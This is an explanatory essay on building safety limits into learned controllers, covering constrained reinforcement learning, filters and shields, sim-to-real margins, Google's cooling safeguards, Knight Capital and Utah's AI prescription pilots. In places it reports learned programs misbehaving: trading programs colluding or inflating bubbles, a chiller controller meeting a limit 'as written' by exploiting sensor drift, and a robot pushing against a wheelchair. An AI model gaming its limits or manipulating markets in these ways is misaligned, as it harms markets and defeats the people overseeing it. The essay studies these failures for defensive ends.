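A trading program's reward is usually profit or a price benchmark, and neither accounts for whether a strategy is legal or destabilizes the market. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* studies programs that plan further ahead. In its model, a few well-informed traders buy aggressively together, which draws in investors who follow rising prices, and then sell together at the top. The programs profit from both the bubble and the crash. A designer who wants to rule out this strategy has to do so in the safety specification.

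The usual limits on order size and losses apply to one firm at a time. Suppose four firms find the 10-point signal, and each limits its program to 2.5 percent of daily volume, the best size for a single trader. If all four trade at the limit, they buy 10 percent together and push the price up by 20 basis points. Each loses 25 while staying within its limit. Their total loss is 100, the same as a single firm would lose by buying 10 percent alone.

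*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains why this could become more likely. Markets can work well even when individual traders make mistakes, as long as they are independent mistakes that tend to cancel out. Programs trained on similar data, or built on the same model, may make the same mistake at once.

A size limit does not prevent collusion, because colluding traders buy less than competing ones. The two traders who held back each bought 1.25 percent, half the limit. A test for retaliation would catch some cases. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a firm's pricing program and test it in a simulated copy of its market, which they cannot do with a human manager. But a program that is merely too cautious would pass, since it does not retaliate. Restricting the programs' memory could prevent retaliation, but Dou and colleagues warn that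 it might make excessive caution worse.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission has already approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, as Dou and colleagues note. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for the ECB forum, Goldstein argues that studying each algorithm in isolation is not sufficient, because its environment consists partly of other algorithms. A firm can test its program against simulated competitors, but only an exchange or a regulator can see all the real competitors' orders and limit the total.

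## Safety limits inside the learning system

A cap on everyone's orders has to come from outside any one trading program. A cooling plant or a robot usually has a single controller, so its designers can build the limits into the learning system. The protection this gives depends on how they write the limits and what the system has to predict to stay within them.

### Maximizing reward within a budget

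The standard way to write such a problem gives each step two numbers instead of one. The reward $r$ measures what the owner wants more of, and the cost $c$ measures harm, such as the number of degrees by which the water misses its target. The learner then solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c_t\right] \le d$$

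where $d$ is the budget for harm. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. However much reward a policy earns, it doesn't qualify if its expected cost exceeds $d$.

An expected cost is an average over many runs, so a limit on it can allow individual runs to exceed the limit, which an owner may not realize. In the heating example with three schedules, A has an expense of 8 and misses the target by 1 degree, B has an expense of 7 and misses by 3, and C has an expense of 7.6 and misses by 2. An owner who can tolerate a miss of at most 2 degrees wants C. But if the designer limits the expected miss to 2 degrees, the best policy is to toss a coin each day between A and B. The average expense is then 7.5, below C's, and the average miss is exactly 2 degrees, but the water misses its target by 3 degrees on half of all days.

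Discounting also weakens the limit for later harm. With $\gamma$ at 0.99 and a step every five minutes, harm 38 hours from now counts about 1 percent as much as harm now. A designer can avoid both problems by requiring the limit to hold at every step, but then the system needs a way to predict which actions would break the limit.

### Penalties, masks and filters

The simplest way to impose a limit is to subtract a penalty from the reward. *Into My Arms* (2026) describes a robot that carries objects and people and can place them in a wheelchair. The real robot has a safety monitor to keep it from tipping over. To match this in simulation, the team ended the run and subtracted 1,000 points whenever the robot lost its stability. Even a penalty this large may not deter a risky action, because a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 1,000 points lowers the expected reward by only 1 point. If the action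 gains 2 points, the policy scores higher on average by taking the risk, ignoring the reward lost when a run ends early.

Software can also tune the weight of the penalty during training. The usual method, Lagrangian relaxation, solves

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; V(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(C(\pi) - d\big)$$

where $V$ is the expected reward and $C$ the expected cost. The weight $\lambda$ rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. In the heating example it would settle at 0.5, where A and B score equally. Nobody has to guess the weight, but the result still concerns only average harm, in the environment where the policy trained, once training has settled.

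A mask removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses. If the mask allows chilled-water settings from 40 to 52 degrees Fahrenheit, the controller will never request 53, whatever the reward. This guarantee covers only the request, so a permitted setting can still let a room overheat on a hot afternoon.

Some masks, known as shields, work out which actions are safe in the current situation. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) tested one on an indoor robot that follows instructions in ordinary language. Before the test, the team certified 77.1 percent of the safety module's possible inputs as provably safe. The robot had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield, compared with a collision rate of 27.8 percent without it. The success rate was 61.1 percent in both cases. The shield depends on correctly calibrated safety sensors.

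A shield also requires knowledge of what each action does. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this requirement is circular when the system's dynamics are unknown, because the learner has to explore to discover them and so takes the risks that the shield should prevent.

A filter predicts the outcome of each action and discards actions that seem likely to break a limit. It can handle limits on quantities the controller influences only indirectly, such as the temperature in a pipe 15 minutes later.

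| Method | What the designer supplies | What it guarantees | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | A weight for each kind of harm | At best, average harm within budget in the training environment | A gain outweighs the penalty |
| Mask | The forbidden actions | The controller never requests one | A permitted action has a harmful effect |
| Filter | Limits on outcomes and a prediction model | The limits hold if the predictions are right | The model is wrong, or no action passes |

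### Cooling two buildings

Luo and colleagues used a mask and a filter together when they adapted the algorithm behind Google's data-centre cooling to two other sites, a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. They worked with Trane Technologies, which provides building control systems.

At each site, the program ran the chiller plant, in which chillers cool the water that circulates through the building and cooling towers release the heat outside. It decided how many chillers, towers and pumps to run and what temperatures and flows to aim for. It had more to control than in the data centres, including several chillers, and demand changed as people came and went.

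The team had no accurate simulator of either plant. It had less than a year of records from the existing rule-based controller, plus about 300 examples a day that the new program collected while in charge. The program retrained its prediction model every day on all the data so far.

The program had 59 limits on its actions, which it could never break, and 24 on outcomes, where the owners could accept small violations. Luo and colleagues considered penalties for breaking the outcome limits but found it very hard to get specific values from the people who knew the buildings. They also couldn't strictly guarantee those limits, because outcomes depend partly on things like the weather. They settled for a filter that would keep outcomes within the limits if its predictions were right.

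Every five minutes, the program generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied all the action limits. Ten neural networks then predicted the energy use of each combination and how far each limited measurement would rise or fall over the next 15 minutes. For an upper limit $u$, the program kept a combination $a$ only if

$$\mu_a + k\,\sigma_a \le u$$

Here $\mu_a$ is the networks' average prediction, $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of their predictions, and $k$ sets the safety margin. The networks had the same design but different random starting weights, so they tended to disagree about settings that were rare in the data.

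Suppose the water must stay at or below 45 degrees and the margin is two standard deviations. A setting predicted to give 44.2 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.3 passes, because 44.2 + 0.6 = 44.8, but one predicted to give 44.5 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.4 fails, because 44.5 + 0.8 = 45.3. The real system used a margin of one standard deviation, so the second setting would have passed at 44.9.

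From the remaining settings, the program usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use after adding a penalty for uncertainty. In 5 percent of decisions it explored instead, favouring promising but uncertain settings. These settings also had to pass the mask and the filter, so the program collected new data without deliberately breaking a limit.

Searching so many settings makes it more likely that some unsafe ones will pass the filter. Suppose 1,000 of the candidates would push the water just past 45 degrees, and the prediction errors are normally distributed with the standard deviation that the networks indicate. About 23 of the 1,000 would pass with a margin of two standard deviations, and about 159 with a margin of one. Warmer water takes less energy to produce, so the program would tend to choose these settings. The networks also learn from the same data, so they may share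 an error, and their agreement would then make a wrong prediction look reliable.

### Three months of alternate days

Luo and colleagues tested the program for three months at each site, alternating it daily with Trane's rule-based controller. They left out the first two hours after each handover because the previous controller's decisions could still affect the plant. They then compared the two controllers only across hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand.

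The program used about 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other. It stayed within the outcome limits most of the time, about as often as the old controller. This is stronger evidence than the three-day test in Darmstadt, because each controller ran in the same building through many kinds of weather. Trane had tuned its controller beforehand, so the savings over an ordinary, untuned plant might be larger.

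The yearly saving is less certain because the tests ran between the warm and cool seasons, and the program saved less when it was hot outside and demand was high. Luo and colleagues suggest that equipment running near full capacity leaves less room for improvement. A building in a hot climate might therefore save less than these two did.

Some of the savings came from a trade-off that the old rules handled crudely. Running the cooling towers harder takes more power but lets the chillers use less. The old controller used a fixed target temperature for water from the towers, while the new one varied the target and usually set it lower.

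### What each building needed

Defining the limits took a great deal of work. Facility managers could recognize a problem when they saw one, but they had never had to list every possible problem in advance. The old controller had probably not needed such a list because it kept to familiar settings. Some limits were also complicated. One maximum temperature depended on six other quantities, some measured and some set by a manager, who might change them.

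The first lists of limits were often too strict. Sometimes the limits conflicted and no setting satisfied them all, so the program returned control to the old rules. In other cases the team noticed that the old controller was doing things the new one was not allowed to do. The team worked with Trane to find out which limits were necessary and relaxed the others. Someone who knew the plant had to make these decisions, because the software could detect a conflict but not determine which limit protected something important.

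A correct limit can also fail because of the sensor data. Luo and colleagues found sensors that were stuck on one value and sensors whose units differed from those in the limits. If an upper limit of 45 is in Fahrenheit and the sensor reports Celsius, water at 20°C passes, even though it is at 68°F.

Sensors drifted as well. In one case, a chiller's own thermometer read 2 degrees higher than the one in the main pipe, where the 45-degree limit applied. The program learned to set the chiller to 47, which gave a reading of 45 in the main pipe. This saved energy and satisfied the limit as written. But if the main thermometer was wrong, the water was really at 47. And if someone recalibrated the chiller's thermometer, the same setting would deliver water at 47 until the program adjusted. The filter applies the limit to the thermometer reading, so someone still has to check that the thermometer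 is accurate.

The most serious problem was that the prediction model often did not account for the program's own actions. The old controller had kept many settings the same throughout the records, so a network could predict energy use well from the weather and demand alone. Its average error was low, but it could not compare one setting with another. A filter built on such a model would pass every candidate or none, because the model would predict the same outcome for all of them.

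Luo and colleagues caught this by testing the model against facts that cooling experts knew. For example, running two chillers when demand is low wastes energy, so the model should predict lower energy use with one. They assembled a few dozen such relationships and used the model's average error on them as the main test before releasing a new version. To make the model pass, they cut its inputs from 176 available measurements to 50, even though this sometimes made its ordinary predictions less accurate. They also trained it only on data from the new program, discarding about ten times as much from the old one. In Google's earlier experiment on a server floor, a few hours of varied data had likewise been more useful than a week of data from routine operation.

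Even with better data, the model could not choose how many chillers to run. The plant could not switch a chiller on and off more than once every two hours, but the model's time horizon was only 15 minutes. The team used expert advice and past data to write a separate rule for this decision, and left the other settings to the learned model.

Luo and colleagues conclude that a team cannot take an existing reinforcement learning algorithm and run it at such a site without adapting it, but the same core algorithm ran in both buildings. A checklist of data faults from the first building also made preparing the second much quicker. The trials were too short to test each change separately, so it isn't clear how much each one contributed or which ones a team at a third building could skip.

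### Margins for a wrong simulator

At the two buildings, the filter learned from the plant it protected. Robots usually learn in a simulator, and a policy that stays within a limit there can still break it on the real machine.

One remedy is a fixed safety margin. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) trained a small drone to avoid obstacles. In its own simulator, the drone's deepest incursion into the forbidden space around obstacles averaged 0.1 mm per flight. In a second, more detailed simulator, the average was 18.8 mm and the worst case was 97.1 mm. The paper proposes enlarging the obstacles by a similar amount during training. The original policy had no incursions when the team repeated ten of the 100 test flights with a real drone, but ten flights are too few to show that incursions are rare. Even if they happened on a quarter of flights,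 there would be about a 6 percent chance of seeing none in ten.

A fixed margin has to be wide enough for the worst situation, so it is wider than necessary everywhere else. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) varies the margin according to how uncertain the simulator's predictions are.

Domain randomization usually checks a safety limit against the average cost across the simulators. Suppose the limit is 10, and a policy has a cost of 4 in half of the simulators and 14 in the other half. The policy passes because its average cost is 9. But if the real robot resembles the second half, the true cost is 14, which is over the limit.

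The team proved a bound on the real cost:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \;\le\; \bar C_{\text{sim}}(\pi) + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\bar D(\pi)$$

$\bar C_{\text{sim}}$ is the average simulated cost. $\bar D$ is the average gap between the simulators' predictions of the next state and what would really happen, across the situations the policy encounters. $L$ measures how strongly a small change in the state can affect later costs. With $\gamma$ at 0.99 and $L$ at 1, an average error of 0.1 per step could add 9.9 to the cost, so small errors can use up a whole budget.

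Nobody can calculate $\bar D$ without data from the real robot. SPiDR therefore runs each action through several simulators and uses their disagreement as a substitute:

$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda\, v(s,a)$$

The term $v$ is the sum of the variances of the predicted next states. If the predictions spread out five times as far, the added penalty is 25 times as large. The budget stays the same, so a policy that enters uncertain situations has less of it left for actual harm.

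As and colleagues prove that a policy that meets this tighter limit also meets the original one on the real robot. The proof requires that the extra cost is at least as large as the effect of the simulator's errors, that future costs change smoothly with the state, and that some policy can meet the tighter limit. The first condition is the hardest to check, because choosing $\lambda$ with certainty would take real data. The designer therefore has to tune a weight again, although this one accounts for the simulator's errors instead of setting the penalty for harm.

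Disagreement also misses errors that all the simulators share. If none of them models a slippery patch on the floor, they may all make the same wrong prediction. In one test of this kind, a simulated race car trained without some of the effects present in the test environment, and SPiDR was the only one of four methods to stay within the limit. But that result depends on how much the missing effects matter and on whether they appear where the simulators already disagree.

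The real-world tests used a remote-controlled race car, with five trials per policy, and a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, with ten. On average, SPiDR stayed within the safety limit on both machines. Ordinary domain randomization met the limit in simulation but far exceeded it in reality. On the car, the cautious policies also did better at the task because they drove more slowly and did not overshoot the target. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward in the move to the real robot, so the extra safety did little to reduce performance there.

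### Training against disturbances

In *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) prepare for unknown dynamics by disturbing the policy's actions during training. They first train a "guide" to move around safely, without a task to complete. In one version, random noise changes the guide's actions. In another, a second learner changes them to try to cause as much harm as possible.

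The guide then supervises a "student" that learns a task in a new environment. The student acts until a safety violation occurs, and then the guide takes over for the rest of the run. This can limit further harm, but it doesn't prevent the first violation.

Zubia and colleagues prove that safety carries over from the training environment to a new one under three assumptions. Both environments must allow the same actions. There must be a way to translate the new environment's states into those of the training environment without losing information that affects safety. The possible dynamics of the new environment must also lie within a bounded range. If these assumptions hold, there is some distance $\delta$ such that a policy that is safe for all dynamics within $\delta$ of those in training will also be safe in the new environment.

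The theorem does not give a value for $\delta$ or show that such a policy exists. If the range is wide, perhaps no policy is safe throughout it. There is also no general formula for how much noise produces a given $\delta$, so the team tested several noise levels.

In these tests, a simulated robot had to avoid hazards while its mass and friction varied from half to one and a half times their training values. The table gives the highest expected cost for each guide across 64 combinations.

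| Training task | Cost limit | No noise | Noise level 0.23 | Noise level 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hazard | 5 | 805 | 2 | 3 |
| Five hazards | 8 | 863 | 91 | 96 |
| Eight hazards and eight movable obstacles | 25 | 537 | 286 | 859 |

At these two levels, noise kept the worst case within the limit only in the simplest task. In the hardest task, the higher level made the worst case much worse. The figures come from a single batch of guides, so they don't show which level is best in general. They do show that a method backed by a sound theorem can still produce a policy that breaks the limit, because training may not find a policy that satisfies the theorem's conditions.

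A guide can also be safe without being helpful. In many of these environments, a robot that stands still harms nothing, and Zubia and colleagues point out that an agent can always fall back on a safe action like this. There may be no such action when running an industrial plant or treating a patient. Switching off a boiler lets the water go cold, and withholding treatment can be fatal. The guarantee is much harder to satisfy where doing nothing is also dangerous.

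### Checking a policy before it takes over

A team can let the policy adapt after transfer instead of preparing it for every difference in advance. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) treats adaptation as a constrained decision problem and estimates hidden properties of the system to guide the policy. *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports that a policy adapted to a real system without losing the general skills it learned in simulation.

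However, each adaptation produces a new policy, and earlier test results do not automatically apply to it. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) presents Dejavu, a method for checking each new policy before it is used. Dejavu runs the real system with a safe policy while training a possible replacement in a simulator. It estimates the replacement's cost from data recorded under the current policy, using importance sampling, the technique that gave so much weight to a few patients in the sepsis studies. Dejavu deploys the replacement only if an upper bound on its expected cost is below the limit.

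The bound comes from a sequence of imaginary bets. The software first scales each run's weighted cost to a number $Y$ between 0 and 1. To test whether the true average could be as high as $m$, it starts with a stake of 1 and updates the stake after each run:

$$K_n = K_{n-1}\,\big(1 + b\,(m - Y_n)\big)$$

The software has to fix the size of the bet, $b$, before the run's result is known. The stake grows when costs are lower than $m$. If the true average were $m$ or higher, the chance that the stake would ever reach 20 would be at most 5 percent, so the software can rule out an average that high once the stake reaches 20. For example, with $m = 0.5$, $b = 1$ and a cost of 0.1 in every run, the stake grows by a factor of 1.4 each time and passes 20 after nine runs.

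Because the bound holds for any number of runs, engineers can check it after every batch of data and stop as soon as it is low enough. With an ordinary confidence interval, repeated checks would raise the chance of a false pass.

Repeated updates create the same problem on a larger scale. If each new policy had a 5 percent chance of wrongly passing its test, an unsafe one would probably get through eventually. Tangri and Calliess therefore divide a single allowance for error among all future tests. In the simplest version, the first test gets half of it, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth, and so on. These fractions add up to 1, so the chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy stays within that allowance, no matter how many updates follow. The full method also passes on the allowance from successful tests so that later ones need less data.

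This guarantee doesn't depend on the simulator's accuracy because the test uses only real data, though a poor simulator wastes time by producing policies that fail the test. This is an advantage over SPiDR, whose guarantee depends on how well disagreement between simulators reflects their errors.

The method needs a safe policy to start with, and the replacement policy has to resemble it closely enough that no run gets an extreme weight. The software caps the weights, and if a true weight exceeds the cap, the estimated cost comes out too low, so an unsafe policy could look safe. Engineers can check for this problem by averaging the weights, which should average 1 and will average less if the cap removes too much.

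Records from existing industrial controllers may not be suitable for this test. Trane's rule-based controller was deterministic, so it always chose the same setting in a given situation. Its records could not have been used to test a policy that behaved differently. The owner would first have to let the controller vary its decisions at random within safe limits.

The test also assumes that the recorded runs are independent samples from an unchanging environment. A chiller that gradually clogs violates this assumption, and so does a market where competitors adapt. Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three simulated benchmarks with deliberately inaccurate training simulators, so it still needs a trial on real equipment.

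Another approach is to state where a policy is safe. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) pairs each policy with a region of conditions in which statistical tests support its safety. In simulation, these regions were larger than those from control-theory methods, by a factor of about 6 for a pole balanced on a cart and 224 for a drone. The team also tested the policies on real versions of both machines. An operator can use the region to decide when to let the policy run, as long as sensors can detect when the system leaves it.

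### Limits that nobody wrote

All these guarantees assume that the definition of harm is correct. SPiDR and Dejavu both allow the simulator and the real system to respond differently to an action, but they use the same cost function for both. If that function omits a type of harm, a better simulator or a stricter test will not correct the omission. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, warns that a policy that succeeds at its task on a real robot "may still transfer an invalid safety assumption".

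In the simulator used for *Into My Arms*, the wheelchair was fixed in place, so some policies learned to push hard against it while setting down their load. The same force would have tipped over a real chair. The 1,000-point penalty did not prevent this because it covered only the robot's own balance. Tightening that limit or testing it with more data would not have helped, since a policy could keep the robot balanced and still knock over the chair. The team solved the problem by enlarging the chair's outline in the simulator, which taught the robot to keep clear of it.

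## Independent safeguards and the rules of each field

A limit on sideways force in the robot's motor electronics could have protected a real wheelchair from the policy that learned to push against a fixed one. The engineer setting that limit would not have needed to think of wheelchairs or know how the team trained the policy. Safeguards like this are separate from the learning system and check its commands or the equipment's behavior, so they can work even when the learning system is completely wrong.

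### One command, step by step

Suppose a learned program running in the cloud controls the temperature of a data centre's chilled water. It sends a setting of 48 degrees Fahrenheit to a computer at the site, which runs simple code that the program cannot change. The computer checks that the setting was sent recently, that 48 degrees is within the permitted range, and that the change from the current setting is small enough for the equipment. If all three conditions hold, the computer passes the setting to the chiller.

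But one chiller is out for repair, and the operators have lowered the top of the range to 46. The site computer rejects the order and keeps the last accepted setting. If the next few orders also fail, or none arrive, a simpler, trusted fallback controller takes over, often the set of rules that ran the plant before.

The fallback has to take over early enough to help. If the room warms at a rate $r$ and the fallback needs a time $\tau$ to stop the rise, the switch has to happen at or below

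$$T_{\text{switch}} = T_{\max} - r\,\tau$$

If the limit is 80 degrees, the temperature rises half a degree per minute and the fallback needs eight minutes, the site computer should switch to the fallback at 76 degrees.

The check also has to fail for different reasons than the learner does. A controller that acts every five minutes makes $N = 105{,}120$ decisions a year. Suppose a share $p$ of its orders, 1 in 10,000, is unsafe, and the site check misses a share $q$ of those, 1 in 1,000. The number of unsafe orders that reach the equipment each year is

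$$N\,p\,q \approx 0.01$$

or about one every 95 years. But the multiplication is valid only if the check's misses have nothing to do with the learner's errors. If a tenth of the unsafe orders come from a faulty thermometer that the check also reads, the check will miss all of those, and about one unsafe order will get through every year. Adding a second thermometer would then do far more good than halving the learner's error rate.

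### Google's data centres

At first, Google's software only recommended changes to data centre cooling, and people carried them out. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, describe neural networks trained on records from thousands of sensors. One group of networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the software could check each recommendation against the operating limits.

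In a live data centre, the system cut the energy used for cooling by 40 percent and the overhead, the energy that does not go to the computers, by 15 percent. These figures are consistent if cooling made up about three eighths of the overhead. Evans and Gao show a typical day on which PUE fell when operators turned the recommendations on and rose when they turned them off. This kind of comparison is fair, but they don't say how many days they tested.

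Operators then told the team that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that by August 2018 the program was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres. Every five minutes it received a snapshot of the plant, chose the settings with the lowest predicted energy use that met its safety constraints, and sent them to the site. Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. The right-hand column gives the main fault each one can contain.

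| Safeguard | Fault it guards against |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimates, which rule out low-confidence actions | Poor predictions for unfamiliar settings |
| Two checks on each action, one in the cloud and one at the site | An order outside the limits, or an error in the cloud software |
| Constant communication between cloud and plant | A lost connection or outdated orders |
| Continuous monitoring for broken constraints | A permitted order with a harmful effect |
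| Automatic failover to a neutral state | A violation when no operator has reacted yet |
| Smooth transfer during a failover | Damage from a sudden change of settings |
| Rules and heuristics as a backup | A plant left without a controller |
| Human override at any time | A danger that nobody wrote down as a limit |

The uncertainty estimates come from the learning system, so they can fail together with the predictions they are supposed to screen. The site's own check does not depend on the learner. It would work just as well if the learner's outputs were random, though the plant would then run under the backup rules most of the time.

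The two checks also use separate lists of constraints. The data-centre operators define the list for the cloud software, and the local control system has its own. A typing error in one list will not necessarily appear in the other. But if both lists omit the same danger, only an operator or monitoring of the right measurement can catch it.

Google's team gave up some of the possible savings for safety by confining the program to a narrower range of conditions. Even so, Gamble and Gao report that the improvement over past performance, measured by the energy needed for each unit of cooling, rose from 12 percent at launch to around 30 percent nine months later. They attribute the rise to additional data.

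That explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than for the later trials in commercial buildings, which alternated controllers daily. The gain is measured against the data centres' own history, so changes in weather, load or equipment could account for part of it. The published curve shows a trailing twelve-month figure, in which the mix of seasons may have shifted. One operator was impressed that the program had learned to use winter conditions to produce colder water. The 30 percent figure does not show a decline from the 40 percent of 2016, because the two figures use different measures and cover different sites.

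Gamble and Gao do not say how often the site rejected an instruction or how often the backup rules took over. Without those counts, an outsider can see that the design was sensible but cannot tell which of the eight safeguards, if any, prevented harm.

### What industry, medicine and finance require

Factories had separate safety systems long before they had learned controllers. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electrical and programmable safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies its approach to process plants such as refineries. Under IEC 61511, engineers generally keep the safety system separate from the control system, so that a control fault does not also disable the emergency shutdown.

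ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) applies these ideas to AI. Following the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, it defines a safety function as one intended to "achieve or maintain a safe state" with respect to a specific hazardous event. This definition assumes that someone has identified the event and that a safe state exists.

TR 5469 is a technical report that offers guidance, and its classification scheme is only an example. The scheme, which also appears in the identical Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), sorts uses of AI by their effect on safety functions:

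- Level A: the AI runs inside the safety-related system.
- Level B: engineers use the AI only while developing that system.
- Level C: the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
- Level D: the AI has no effect on the safety function, because engineers have kept the two sufficiently apart.

A separate scale rates the technology by how far engineers can show that it has the required safety properties. Under the scheme, no adequate method is known for technology in the lowest class at levels A to C. At level D, the existing approach to risk reduction suffices for every class, and this is the only level at which the AI may keep learning while in use. The owner of a hard-to-verify learner therefore has a strong reason to put the protection outside the learner.

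Closed-loop medical devices measure a patient and adjust treatment automatically. In its 2023 guidance on these devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also asks manufacturers to plan a fallback mode for when automatic control fails. For example, an insulin pump that responds to a glucose sensor can return to a preset rate of insulin if it loses the sensor.

In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to authorize changes to AI devices in advance. A manufacturer can submit a plan that states which changes it intends to make after approval, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. A change outside the plan may still need a new application.

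Finance relies more on limits applied before each order. In the United States, the 2010 market access rule (Rule 15c3-5) requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls reasonably designed to stop orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an erroneous price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The European Union's MiFID II rules, in force since 2018, set similar limits for firms that trade by algorithm and require a "kill" function that can cancel all of a firm's outstanding orders.

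| Rules | Protection outside the controller | Treatment of changes |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 and 61511 | Protective functions that bring the plant to a safe state | Engineers assess a change and repeat the affected tests |
| FDA, closed-loop and AI devices | A planned fallback mode | A new application, or a plan authorized in advance |
| US market access rule | Capital, price and size limits before an order goes out | Regular review, with yearly certification by the chief executive |
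| EU algorithmic trading rules | Limits before each order, live monitoring and a kill function | Tests before deployment or a substantial update |

### Knight Capital

A failure at the US broker Knight Capital on August 1, 2012 showed how much damage automated orders can do when nothing stops them. Knight's order router followed fixed instructions rather than learning, and an old piece of code ran by mistake. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

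Knight's router split large customer orders into smaller ones. Knight had stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and nobody retested the function. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers, and Knight's procedures did not require a second person to check.

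When the market opened, the eighth server read the flag, started Power Peg and kept sending orders because the counter no longer stopped it. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and $3.15 billion of unintended short positions, which are bets that a price will fall. It lost more than $460 million.

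Other traders were affected too. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10 percent.

Knight had several controls, but none stopped the router. A price cap did not apply to orders that had arrived before the opening. The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. The firm's main risk monitor depended on staff watching a screen, which did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the opening, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

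If the $6.65 billion in positions built up evenly over 45 minutes, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so a connected $2 million limit on the account would have triggered in less than a second. The SEC also points out that Knight had no control comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a control could have stopped the trading without any information about Power Peg, because millions of orders left the router for the 212 that entered it.

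While trying to fix the problem, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, so the flag started Power Peg there too. Going back to an earlier version is a common fallback, but Knight's earlier version contained the fault. A fallback controller therefore needs its own tests under current conditions, especially if it has not run for years.

The SEC found that Knight had violated the market access rule, in its first enforcement action under that rule. Knight agreed to pay $12 million (SEC, 2013), far less than its trading loss. In its order, the SEC also criticized Knight's response to an earlier incident, in which a trading desk had used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight had fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

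### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Safeguards can also be specific to a single product in a single state. In October 2026, Utah allowed an AI system from Nolla Health to issue initial prescriptions for acne. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), the system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. The list works as a mask, restricting the system's choices whatever it infers from a patient's answers and face scan.

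Physician review becomes lighter in stages, according to the company's description in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

| Stage | Patients | Physician review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
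| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect | None stated |

To move to the next stage, the company needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. In the first stage, the agreement target is the main test of the AI itself, because physicians can stop a dangerous prescription before it harms anyone. The absence of adverse events then shows that the AI and two physicians are safe together, but the next stage permits a different arrangement.

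Rare harm could escape notice in the second stage. If one patient in 1,000 suffered a serious reaction, the chance of seeing no such reaction among 500 patients would be about 61 percent. In the third stage, if the system issued three unsuitable prescriptions in a month, a 10 percent sample would have about a 27 percent chance of including any of them. The review of side effects would catch some of those the sample missed, but only after the patient had used the drug.

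These numbers may be acceptable for acne, which the company calls well understood and low risk. A patient can usually stop using a cream without danger, and can still see a doctor if the AI declines to prescribe. The same thresholds would be much too loose for a drug that can kill at twice the right dose.

The state's contract adds legal limits. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months and covers only the activities in the company's approved proposal. All parties must sign any change to the proposal, which includes the safety protocol. The company may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm from the AI's output.

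Utah set different terms for an earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions, and physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars the AI from issuing new prescriptions, changing treatment plans or handling controlled substances.

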